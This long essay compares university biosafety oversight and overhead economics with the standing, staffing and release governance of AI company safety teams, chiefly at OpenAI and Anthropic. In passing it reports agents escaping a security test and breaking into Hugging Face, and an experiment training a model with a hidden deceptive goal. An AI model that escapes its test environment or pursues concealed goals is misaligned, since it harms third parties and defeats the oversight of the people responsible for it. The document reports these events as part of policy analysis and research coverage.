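Universities earn overhead on only some direct costs. Under the federal definition in the eCFR, these include salaries, benefits, supplies, services and travel, but not equipment, capital spending, patient care, rent, tuition, scholarships or payments that help people attend events such as training courses. If the laboratory passes part of the project to another institution, only the first $50,000 of that subaward counts. At the 55 percent rate, a professor who spends $300,000 on technicians therefore brings in $165,000 of overhead, while one who spends it on a microscope brings in no overhead.

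These exclusions make a university's real rate much lower than its official one. Suppose the same laboratory also buys the $300,000 microscope, pays $100,000 in tuition for its students and spends $200,000 on a subaward beyond the part that counts toward overhead. Its direct costs are now $2.6 million, but the overhead is still $1.1 million, or 42 percent of direct costs, which matches the national average. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) studied 354 institutions that receive most of NIH's outside research funding. Their negotiated rates averaged 58 percent, but NIH paid 42 percent of direct costs. The difference is partly due to lower rates on some kinds of grant, such as training grants, on which NIH pays at most 8 percent.

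The negotiated rate itself comes from a formula:

rate = (administration costs ÷ eligible direct costs, up to 26 percent) + (facilities costs ÷ eligible direct costs)

The government introduced the 26 percent limit on administration in 1991, after Stanford University charged it for an antique commode and depreciation on a yacht. A rate of 55 percent might therefore consist of 26 points for administration and 29 for facilities. If administration costs 32 percent, the university pays the other six points itself, or $120,000 a year for the laboratory in the example.

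### Whether a university can afford to lose the laboratory

Universities say that overhead repays real costs and often falls short of them, though critics sometimes treat it as profit, which would give a university an obvious motive to indulge its best-funded scientists. Federal statistics support the universities. *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts unrecovered indirect costs at $7.07 billion in fiscal year 2024, almost a quarter of the $30.2 billion that institutions spent on research from their own funds. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, uses the same figures to argue that its members subsidise research.

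Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that US universities recover about 70 percent of the overhead costs of their federal research. The University of California, San Francisco, recovered 64 percent in 2014. Caps and exclusions explained about two-thirds of its shortfall, and the outcome of its negotiations explained the rest.

These estimates depend on judgements about what counts as a cost of research. For example, a university has to decide how much of its library serves federal projects, and may survey people at the door to find out. Azoulay and colleagues also disclose that they all work at research universities that a policy change could affect. But federal auditors review the proposals, and many universities probably do lose money on administration because of the 26 percent limit.

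If the 70 percent average applied to the laboratory in the example, its share of the university's costs would be about $1.57 million a year. The university would recover $1.1 million and pay the remaining $470,000. These figures might seem to give a dean little reason to keep the professor.

However, the university has already built the laboratory and hired the staff who support it. If the professor leaves in June, the university saves on electricity and waste disposal, but it still owes money on the building and employs the grants office. Suppose it saves $500,000 of the $1.57 million in costs in the first year. It also loses $1.1 million in overhead payments, so it is $600,000 worse off.

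| | 55 percent rate | 15 percent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead the university receives | $1.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Shared costs of the laboratory | $1.57 million | $1.57 million |
| Shortfall while the professor stays | $0.47 million | $1.27 million |
| Effect on the budget in the first year after the professor leaves | $0.6 million worse | $0.2 million better |

Both sides can therefore be right, because research can lose money over the long run while a sudden departure still causes a budget shortfall. In this example, a departure leaves the university worse off if it eliminates less than 70 percent of the laboratory's shared costs. The shortfall lasts until another funded scientist moves in or the university finds a cheaper use for the space.

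A professor's financial leverage should therefore vary between universities. It should be small where several funded groups are waiting for space, and large where the university has just borrowed to put up a research building, because a university that builds in expectation of future grants needs people who will win them. Since 1982 universities have been able to recover the interest on construction debt through overhead, and Azoulay and colleagues cite a suggestion that this may have encouraged a campus building boom.

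Grants can also pay part of a professor's salary. If a grant covers $100,000 of it, the university saves that amount and, at a 55 percent overhead rate, receives another $55,000. Azoulay and colleagues quote a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, who wrote that an institution paying its professors from its own funds is "doubly disadvantaged". A medical school where grants pay most of the faculty's salaries therefore has more to lose than overhead when a professor leaves.

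### Whether high earners get lighter penalties

The arithmetic gives universities a motive for leniency but doesn't show that they act on it. The inspection records from the large eastern university link funding to violations, but they don't cover how the university responded. Well-funded investigators could have had more violations and still faced the same penalties as everyone else.

The same university closed laboratories for fraud but not for safety faults, which suggests that grant income did not protect investigators from every charge. Perhaps the university acted faster on offences that directly threatened its relations with the agencies that fund it. It may also have had clearer procedures for fraud than for safety faults such as unlabelled bottles.

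The cases of Gary Splitter and Ralph Baric also leave the question open, because neither shows how his university would have treated a scientist with less funding who had done the same thing.

None of this evidence compares the biosafety penalties given to researchers with different levels of grant income. A comparison would need to match researchers with similar violations and record how many warnings each received and how long the university waited before sanctioning them. Cases of research misconduct or sexual harassment might be easier to compare, since universities usually investigate them formally and reach a written decision. But a harassment case has a complainant who can appeal or sue, while a laboratory whose safety training has lapsed may draw no complaint. Leniency could therefore be more common in biosafety cases than in harassment cases, even at the same university.

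An inspector may not know how much overhead a laboratory brings in, but the dean who has to approve a suspension probably does. If that money makes universities more lenient, the effect is more likely to appear when a case reaches senior administrators than during the inspection.

### The attempt to cap overhead at 15 percent

In February 2025, NIH announced that it would pay every institution a 15 percent rate for indirect costs, on both current and new grants. According to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*, the agency expected to save $4 billion and planned to spend it on direct research costs. A federal judge blocked the policy in March and made the block permanent in April. In January 2026, an appeals court unanimously upheld that decision, finding that NIH had broken federal law and its own regulations. Congress had required NIH to keep to negotiated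 rates since President Trump's first term.

The administration then let the deadline to appeal to the Supreme Court pass, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in April in *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*. Judges also blocked similar caps at the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense. In August a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of the university association that had defeated the Defense Department's cap, according to Thomas and Scarcella (2026) in *US must pay university group’s legal fees in case over Pentagon research*.

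In April 2026, the administration was still proposing a 15 percent cap on overhead for NIH grants, according to Zhang (2026) in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*. Around the end of May, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a broad new rule on federal grants. The rule would not change rate negotiations. OMB attributes this to instructions from Congress, according to *Summary of Uniform Guidance Issues*, an analysis by APLU, an association of public universities. But the rule would tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates when proposals are otherwise equal, and political appointees would make those decisions. It would also stop grants from covering costs such as journal subscriptions unless the agency had approved them in advance.

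In September, Congress barred OMB from finalising its proposed grants rule through December 11, 2026. On November 18, the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) called for an extension in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). AIBS opposes the rule and warns that some agencies are already writing parts of it into their own policies. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal.

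### What a lower rate would do to a professor's leverage

At a 15 percent rate, the university would have less to lose from a departure. In the example above, if the professor leaves, the university loses $600,000 in the first year under the 55 percent rate but gains $200,000 under the 15 percent rate. A dean looking only at overhead would have no financial reason to overlook a safety problem at the lower rate. A rival university would also have less to gain from hiring the professor. UCLA gave Patrick Harran $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. Before subtracting the costs of supporting the group, overhead of $1.1 million a year would match that sum in about three years, while $300,000 a year would take more than ten.

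But universities want grants for other reasons too. After the Second World War, NIH paid 8 percent for overhead. The limit rose to 15 percent in 1958 and 20 percent in 1963, and Congress removed it in 1966. Universities complained throughout that they were losing money, and an administrator at the University of Minnesota wrote in 1951 that the costs were diverting resources from teaching. Yet NIH's grant programme grew faster than expected, even at 8 percent. Universities evidently valued the research, the reputation or the salaries enough to take grants that did not cover their full cost, and a star researcher would still bring all of these.

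A cap would also leave universities poorer. For every $100 of direct costs, NIH now pays an average of $42 in overhead. If it paid $15, its total payment would fall from $142 to $115, or by about 19 percent. Azoulay and colleagues project that at least a dozen institutions would each lose more than $100 million a year. Such a university might try harder to keep researchers who have money from industry or a private foundation. It might also cut the safety office, because overhead helps to pay for compliance. The officer might then have less time to visit the laboratory, even though the professor would have less power over the dean.

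OMB's proposed preference for low rates could strengthen some professors' bargaining position. A scientist at a university with a 65 percent rate could argue that moving to one with a lower rate would improve the chance of winning grants. The effect would probably be small if agencies applied the preference only to proposals that were otherwise equal. According to AIBS, the rule would also let agencies end active grants when their priorities changed. That would make future grant income a less reliable source of leverage for any professor.

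### How outside offers work

A professor usually shows that they might really leave by getting an offer from another university. The department chair takes it to the dean, who may respond with a retention package. This can include a raise, more space, new equipment, money for staff, less teaching or a job for the professor's spouse. Much of the package benefits the laboratory, and the university keeps the building and some of the equipment if the professor later leaves.

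Such negotiations can affect safety even if nobody mentions it. A dean who has spent a month persuading a professor to stay is unlikely to want the biosafety officer to suspend the professor's laboratory that week. These talks are normally confidential, so the officer may not know about the offer and may see only that the dean has stopped answering emails.

The same negotiation also gives the dean leverage. If a professor wants to add ten people to a laboratory that already fails inspections, the dean could agree on the condition that the package also pays for an experienced laboratory manager.

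A professor's threat to leave over a safety dispute is less convincing than a threat to leave over pay. The new university would probably take NIH money and have to follow the same federal rules. Its safety office might be more lenient, but its biosafety committee would still have to approve the professor's projects. Moving also takes months, and some students may not want to go.

AI researchers can escape rules they dislike more easily than biologists can, because AI companies write much of their own safety policy. A capability researcher who objects to one company's testing requirements may find a rival with looser ones.

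### Pay offers and the OpenAI letter

The sums in AI have been much larger. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a small number of senior hires were getting offers close to that size. The New York Times later reported that Meta had recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's chief research officer responded to departures from OpenAI by telling staff that the company was adjusting its pay.

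These offers show that some companies would pay far more to recruit one person than a university spends on setting up an entire laboratory, but they were the most extreme of 2025 and don't indicate what an ordinary researcher could get then or later. Most of the money went to the researcher rather than to resources they could take to another employer. A professor can often take grants and some equipment to a new university, but an AI researcher has to leave the company's code, data and chips behind. For work on the largest models, the threat to leave is therefore strongest when another company with enough computing power wants to hire the researcher.

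In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's dismissal by collectively threatening to leave. The board had dismissed him on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft, which had said it would hire them, unless the board reinstated him and then stepped down. One signatory, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

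OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but could not make the decision last. When a professor leaves, the university loses one laboratory's grants, whereas OpenAI might have lost nearly everyone who knew how to build its models. Microsoft's offer also meant that employees would not have to look for jobs individually.

The letter is weaker evidence of what staff thought about safety. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because their colleagues had. Many also had money at stake, since employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. No one knows how many would have gone to Microsoft, because the threat worked before they had to decide. The episode does show that staff can overrule a board, and they could use the same power to defend a safety decision or to remove the people who made it.

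### When safety researchers threaten to leave

Many AI safety researchers can threaten to leave for a rival company. They know how to train and test large models, and a rival may want those skills for safety work or for improving capabilities. Few biosafety officers have this leverage. They can also find other jobs, but they take no grants with them, and the university can advertise the post. A resignation would matter most where federal rules require a biosafety officer, such as at Biosafety Level 3. Even there, the university can continue the research if it promptly hires a replacement.

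A safety researcher's threat to leave is likely to change a decision only if the company thinks losing them would be worse than giving in. If the researcher is the only person who understands a test that the company needs before launch, their departure might delay the model anyway, so the company may prefer to give them another two weeks. If colleagues can finish the test, or if executives think a rival is about to release a better model, the company may let the researcher leave.

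The researcher's pay can also weaken the threat to leave. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that they receive over several years, so someone who resigns may give up a large sum. The shares may also lose value if the company postpones an important model, so a safety researcher who asks for a delay could be arguing against their own financial interest. A biosafety officer's salary normally doesn't depend on whether a particular experiment goes ahead.

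A more basic problem with leaving is that it removes an objector. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety team oppose a release. If the two most determined resign, the share of objectors on the team falls from 40 to 25 percent. The company may then hire replacements who are more comfortable with its plans. It also still has the model after a safety researcher leaves, whereas a professor who leaves a university over a safety dispute takes the hazardous work along.

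A resignation can still have some effect. The researcher may warn the public or legislators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and may strengthen a rival's safety team. Executives who want to prevent a second resignation may also be more willing to listen to the colleagues who stay. But someone who has left can no longer test the company's next model or see the test results before its release.

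An AI safety researcher's threat to resign is most useful before they act on it, while they can still offer to stay in return for something specific, such as another round of testing. The threat is more credible from a group, because a company that can replace one researcher may struggle to replace a whole team just before a launch. University biosafety offices rarely have enough staff to try this, and even a mass resignation would leave the professors' grants in place.

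## Who staffs AI safety teams and whom they answer to

An AI company's safety team may train models of its own. In 2023 a reporter sat in on a meeting of Anthropic's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, research scientist Evan Hubinger was working on a version of the company's model, Claude, that would deceive its users. It would openly aim to give helpful answers and secretly aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether the deception would survive reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training a model on people's preferences.

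Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and former physics professor, led the meeting and warned Hubinger not to assume that it would. A university could match this arrangement only if its biosafety officer ran a laboratory and one of the university's leaders came to her group meetings. By November 2025 Kaplan was chief science officer and helped oversee the development of Anthropic's main models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Anthropic's safety researchers have had unusually good access to a senior executive, but his job also includes improving the models.

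### Leaders and superiors at five companies

None of the five companies compared here is known to publish a current count of its safety staff. Most public information about the leaders of their safety teams comes from job titles, press reports and the researchers' own posts, and some of it is a year or two old.

| Company | Named safety leaders | Place in the company | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dylan Scandinaro, head of preparedness (February 2026) | Safety Systems, a group inside the company | No known figure |
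| Anthropic | Jan Leike (2025) and Evan Hubinger (2026), each described as leading alignment science | Research, with no known public chart of reporting lines | No known total, but more than 100 people joining from other work |
| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah, among others (August 2024) | A safety organisation that also trains the Gemini models to be safe | Growth rates only |
| Meta | Summer Yue, director of alignment (early 2026) | Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the models | No known figure |
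| xAI | No known leader | No known separate department | No known figure |

Observer lists Leike as alignment science lead. Ten months later, Stanciuc (2026) gave Hubinger that title in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. One may have succeeded the other, or they may lead different parts of the work. Observer is clearer about engineering, where the chief technology officer and chief architect report to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei.

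Anthropic had to disclose more about who controls it when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus by the newsletter writer thezvi. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that four of them can decide an ordinary issue. An alignment researcher at Anthropic therefore answers, above the managers, to a small group that includes the chief executive, the president and the chief science officer.

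Thezvi describes a class of shares that lets Anthropic's employees vote on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that elects a majority of the board. Biosafety officers have nothing comparable. But the votes belong to employees in general, so a safety team would need the support of many colleagues.

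Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, was the team's executive sponsor. The team published research on how models work internally and tested models for dangerous capabilities. A sister team did the safety training for the Gemini models that Google was selling, so the safety organisation was partly responsible for the product.

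Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group developing generative AI products. The company said they would continue to support responsible development. Working closer to the products may have helped them notice problems earlier, but it also put them under managers who had products to deliver. A former employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told The Verge in February 2026 that safety there was a "dead org". Musk has argued that safety is everyone's job and that a separate department would mainly reassure outsiders. Universities also hold everyone at the bench responsible for safety, but they still have someone else inspect the labs.

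### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

An alignment researcher needs computing power as a biosafety officer needs time to visit laboratories. Testing a method for controlling large models requires training and running such models on chips that the company could otherwise use to improve its products. The share of chips a safety team gets is therefore a fair measure of its standing. OpenAI once promised one of its safety teams a specific share.

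In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, a fifth of the old total is only 2 percent of the new one. The announcement also did not specify how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could fall well behind in the first year and still say it intended to keep the promise.

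The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to its other research groups. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing a fifth.

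Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record and said they would delay a release if a model needed more time to meet its safety standard. They did not say how much computing power the team had received. Leike had a grievance, and Fortune's sources were anonymous, but OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the figure.

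In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people after about sixteen months. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation, and the team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

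OpenAI kept its Preparedness team, which tests models for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It advertised for a new head in December 2025, placing the job within Safety Systems, and hired Scandinaro from Anthropic two months later. Reorganising a team removes the manager who can ask for computing power on its behalf, and makes an old promise hard to enforce because nobody is left to claim what was promised. It does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, since the same people may continue it elsewhere.

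### Three percentages that measure different things

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of about 20 percent, this one for the extra computing used by its safety monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A month earlier, the company's agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring of its most capable models. The monitoring looks for attempts to get unauthorised access, steal data, cause damage or get around safeguards, according to a Russian news report, Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. According to the same report, the 20 percent is a share of the computing used by the monitored models, not of all OpenAI's computing.

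In September OpenAI said that it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety work. This figure may overlap with August's. If the monitored models used a hypothetical 30 percent of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would take another 6 percent of the total, which by itself falls within the 5 to 10 percent range. The alignment researchers might then have gained nothing. If the September figure excludes monitoring, they might have gained more computing power than the Superalignment team ever had.

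To judge the shift, an outsider would need to know how much went to safety work before, how long the change will last and who chooses the projects. They would also need to know how OpenAI defines safety work, which is hard to define. In *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, OpenAI describes its plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system could also be an automated safety researcher. A company could sincerely count part of the same project as either safety work or capability work.

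Monitoring also matters less for a safety team's standing than research or testing does. Once engineers have built a monitor, it runs on every job, no matter who ordered the job, and nobody has to argue for it each time. This improves safety, as a fume hood alarm does, but the number of chips used for monitoring doesn't indicate whether executives listen when a safety researcher objects to the next model.

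### More than a hundred people move at Anthropic

Anthropic had been vaguer about its spending. In September 2026 its chief executive wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing people about AI's risks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, gives a number and presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards rules that Amodei wants the law to impose on every company.

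Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and would now move more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. The first group came mainly from pre-training (the longest stage of training), reinforcement learning (which follows it) and the teams that run finished models efficiently. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes the additional people as technical employees.

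A hundred people are just under 2 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but many employees work in sales, law or other jobs unrelated to training models. If a third of all employees were technical, which is only a guess, the move would involve nearly 6 percent of the technical staff. The loss to the capability teams could be even larger because the group includes team leaders. A university that did the same would ask several of its best-funded professors to spend their time on biosafety.

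The announcement does not state how many people worked on safety before, whether the newcomers will stay, or how many will work on each problem. Security is one of the four areas they will work on, and Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Preventing theft of a model protects the public, but also the company's most valuable property. An engineer who spends six months replacing outside software does useful safety work without having to tell an executive that a model is too dangerous.

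Headcount is also a poorer measure of effort than it used to be. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If the reassigned people bring an average number of agents with them, the shift in effort could be much larger than the shift in headcount, though it could be smaller if they don't get the computing power to run those agents.

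Agents may help more with some parts of safety work than with others. Wilmers and colleagues, who studied their own employer, describe human attention as the limit on what agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A safety researcher can use agents to run a hundred tests overnight, but someone has to decide which failures are serious and persuade the people who want to continue.

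### What a researcher gains over an inspector

After the fatal fire at UCLA, a deputy fire marshal could not judge whether the group had transferred its chemical properly, because he was not a chemist. An AI safety researcher who has trained large models, by contrast, can usually tell whether a capability researcher's explanation for a bad test result makes sense, and she can rerun the test. She also sees code, internal discussions and unfinished models, while a biosafety officer may rely on the description the investigator submits.

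A recruit's choice of employer gives her some influence before she starts work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He claims that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, but it is plausible in a market where a few companies compete for the same people.

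The same recruitment can produce a team that agrees too easily. Thezvi suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. People who think the company should not build frontier models are less likely to apply. Those who join may disagree strongly about a particular test or release but still share the belief that the company should be at the frontier. Biosafety officers also mostly believe in the research they oversee, but they don't usually have to believe in their university's strategy for outcompeting others.

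The group of people who do this work is also small. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went the other way. At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the outside research on AI safety, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Such moves spread knowledge between organisations, and they also mean that the same person may be a funder, a critic and a future colleague.

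Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to agree. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later it said it would postpone training its next model, a decision that risked the money of executives and staff who owned shares.

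Safety work can also improve a product. Researchers concerned with safety, including Amodei and Leike, did much of the early work on learning from human feedback, which later helped turn language models into assistants that people would pay for. Executives can see a commercial return in such work, which helps a safety team get chips. It may also push the team towards profitable problems and away from tests that could only produce a reason for delay.

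Anthropic now has to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. After training a model that advances the frontier, it plans to wait 14 days before using it for research on improving capabilities. Mathur reports that the restriction does not cover alignment, safety and security work once the company has cleared the model for internal use. A capabilities researcher may therefore have a reason to describe a project as alignment, and a safety researcher who reports to the same managers may have to decide whether that description is honest.

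Biosafety officers avoid some of these conflicts because they usually belong to a separate office. But Huising's study of a university's safety staff found that working near researchers could make rules easier to enforce. An AI safety team may therefore benefit from working near capability researchers, even if it does not benefit from sharing their boss and bonus scheme. A company could seat the two groups together and have someone other than the researchers' boss decide the safety team's pay.

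### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Research on how such staff fare inside companies began with responsible-AI teams, which are older than safety teams and work on problems such as bias, privacy and misuse in ordinary products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. It found that official policies often had little to do with what product teams did.

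The workers described three obstacles. Companies organised their work around launches, so ethical problems had to be addressed under launch deadlines. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the workers relied on for information and cooperation. As a result, people who raised a problem often put their careers at considerable risk, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised groups.

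All three obstacles could apply to frontier safety teams, though probably to different degrees. A test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack produces a number, which a complaint about unfairness may not. Launch dates and reorganisations are at least as common in frontier companies, and OpenAI is a good example of a company that has reorganised. Health physicists at Eastern had decades to build relationships with laboratories, while OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had less than a year and a half.

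Two other studies reached similar conclusions. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as critical press coverage. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful engineers, despite their technical skill, often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they depended on their jobs and partly because their employers rewarded other things.

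Like the interviews with university safety staff, these interviews may overstate how frustrated staff are, since people with more frustrations may be more willing to discuss them. They also predate today's frontier safety teams, some of which have more money, status and access to executives than a responsible-AI team had in 2021. Interviewing both safety and capability researchers about the same disputes would be more informative.

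No known study of AI companies is comparable to Basbug and colleagues' study of five years of laboratory inspections. The data for one may exist, because companies keep records of test results, code changes and requests for chips. A researcher could use these records to check whether projects led by a company's most valued people took longer to fix the problems that safety staff reported, or got more exemptions. But the companies would have to provide the records, and they have little reason to do so.

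### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly on September 8, 2026. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had spent three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he chose for its reputation on safety. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

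Coxon resigned two months before his shares were due to vest, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for his employer. His experience also gave the warning weight, since he had helped build GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. But his resignation is poor evidence of how Anthropic treats its safety staff, because he had moved from training models to safety research only a week earlier and his complaint was about the race between companies. The published accounts do not describe a safety finding that his managers ignored.

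The replies from people who stayed may be more informative. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. A university biosafety officer who announced that the university's laboratories might kill everyone would probably not stay in the job. Hubinger could evidently criticise Anthropic freely, at least on this occasion, but that does not mean he had the power to change what it does.

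Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his first call to slow AI development. He attributed his change of mind partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer, and given the essay's length, he may well have started it before Coxon wrote anything. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing or tone, or had no effect.

One departure from a company of about 5,300 people also can't show how many others share the view. Some who agree will have stayed for the money or because they think they can do more from inside, and others will have left without posting about it. A company could learn more by using its own records to compare how often safety staff and other researchers leave, and by asking those who leave whether they had raised a concern and what their manager did about it.

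## Who can delay an AI model's training or release

A safety researcher at an AI company may run the test that shows a model is dangerous, but someone else usually decides what to do about the result. Companies name that person in their safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and some form of oversight among the features these frameworks share.

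### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (latest known version April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development.

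Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company employees. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards, and it should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

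The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster".

At UMass Dartmouth, a senior administrator can halt a project that the biosafety committee has approved but cannot approve one without the committee. OpenAI's chief executive can halt a project that the company's Safety Advisory Group supports, and can also approve one without the group's agreement. The group is therefore more like a biosafety officer who gives advice than a committee that grants permission, even though its members may understand the models as well as anyone in the company.

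OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance, so any reversal may come after the launch. The committee has some independence. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) reports that its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and that Altman had left it the previous September. The article also reports that OpenAI had not named the members of the advisory group.

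Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework. Unlike the public, they also have a right to ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A safety researcher should therefore be able to find out if leaders released a model against the group's advice.

### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. No rewritten version is known to have appeared by the start of December.

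The delay matters because OpenAI had written in the existing version that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical capability. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and AFP reported that the rollout began two days later. OpenAI set out safeguards for Astra, but it wrote them when it already had the model. A university would be in a similar position if it wrote its Level 4 rules after growing its first Level 4 virus.

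OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release it unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Important changes go to the board's safety committee for oversight, but the document does not mention the committee's approval.

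In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI called this requirement an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make it routine. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the outcome of these reviews but does not have to.

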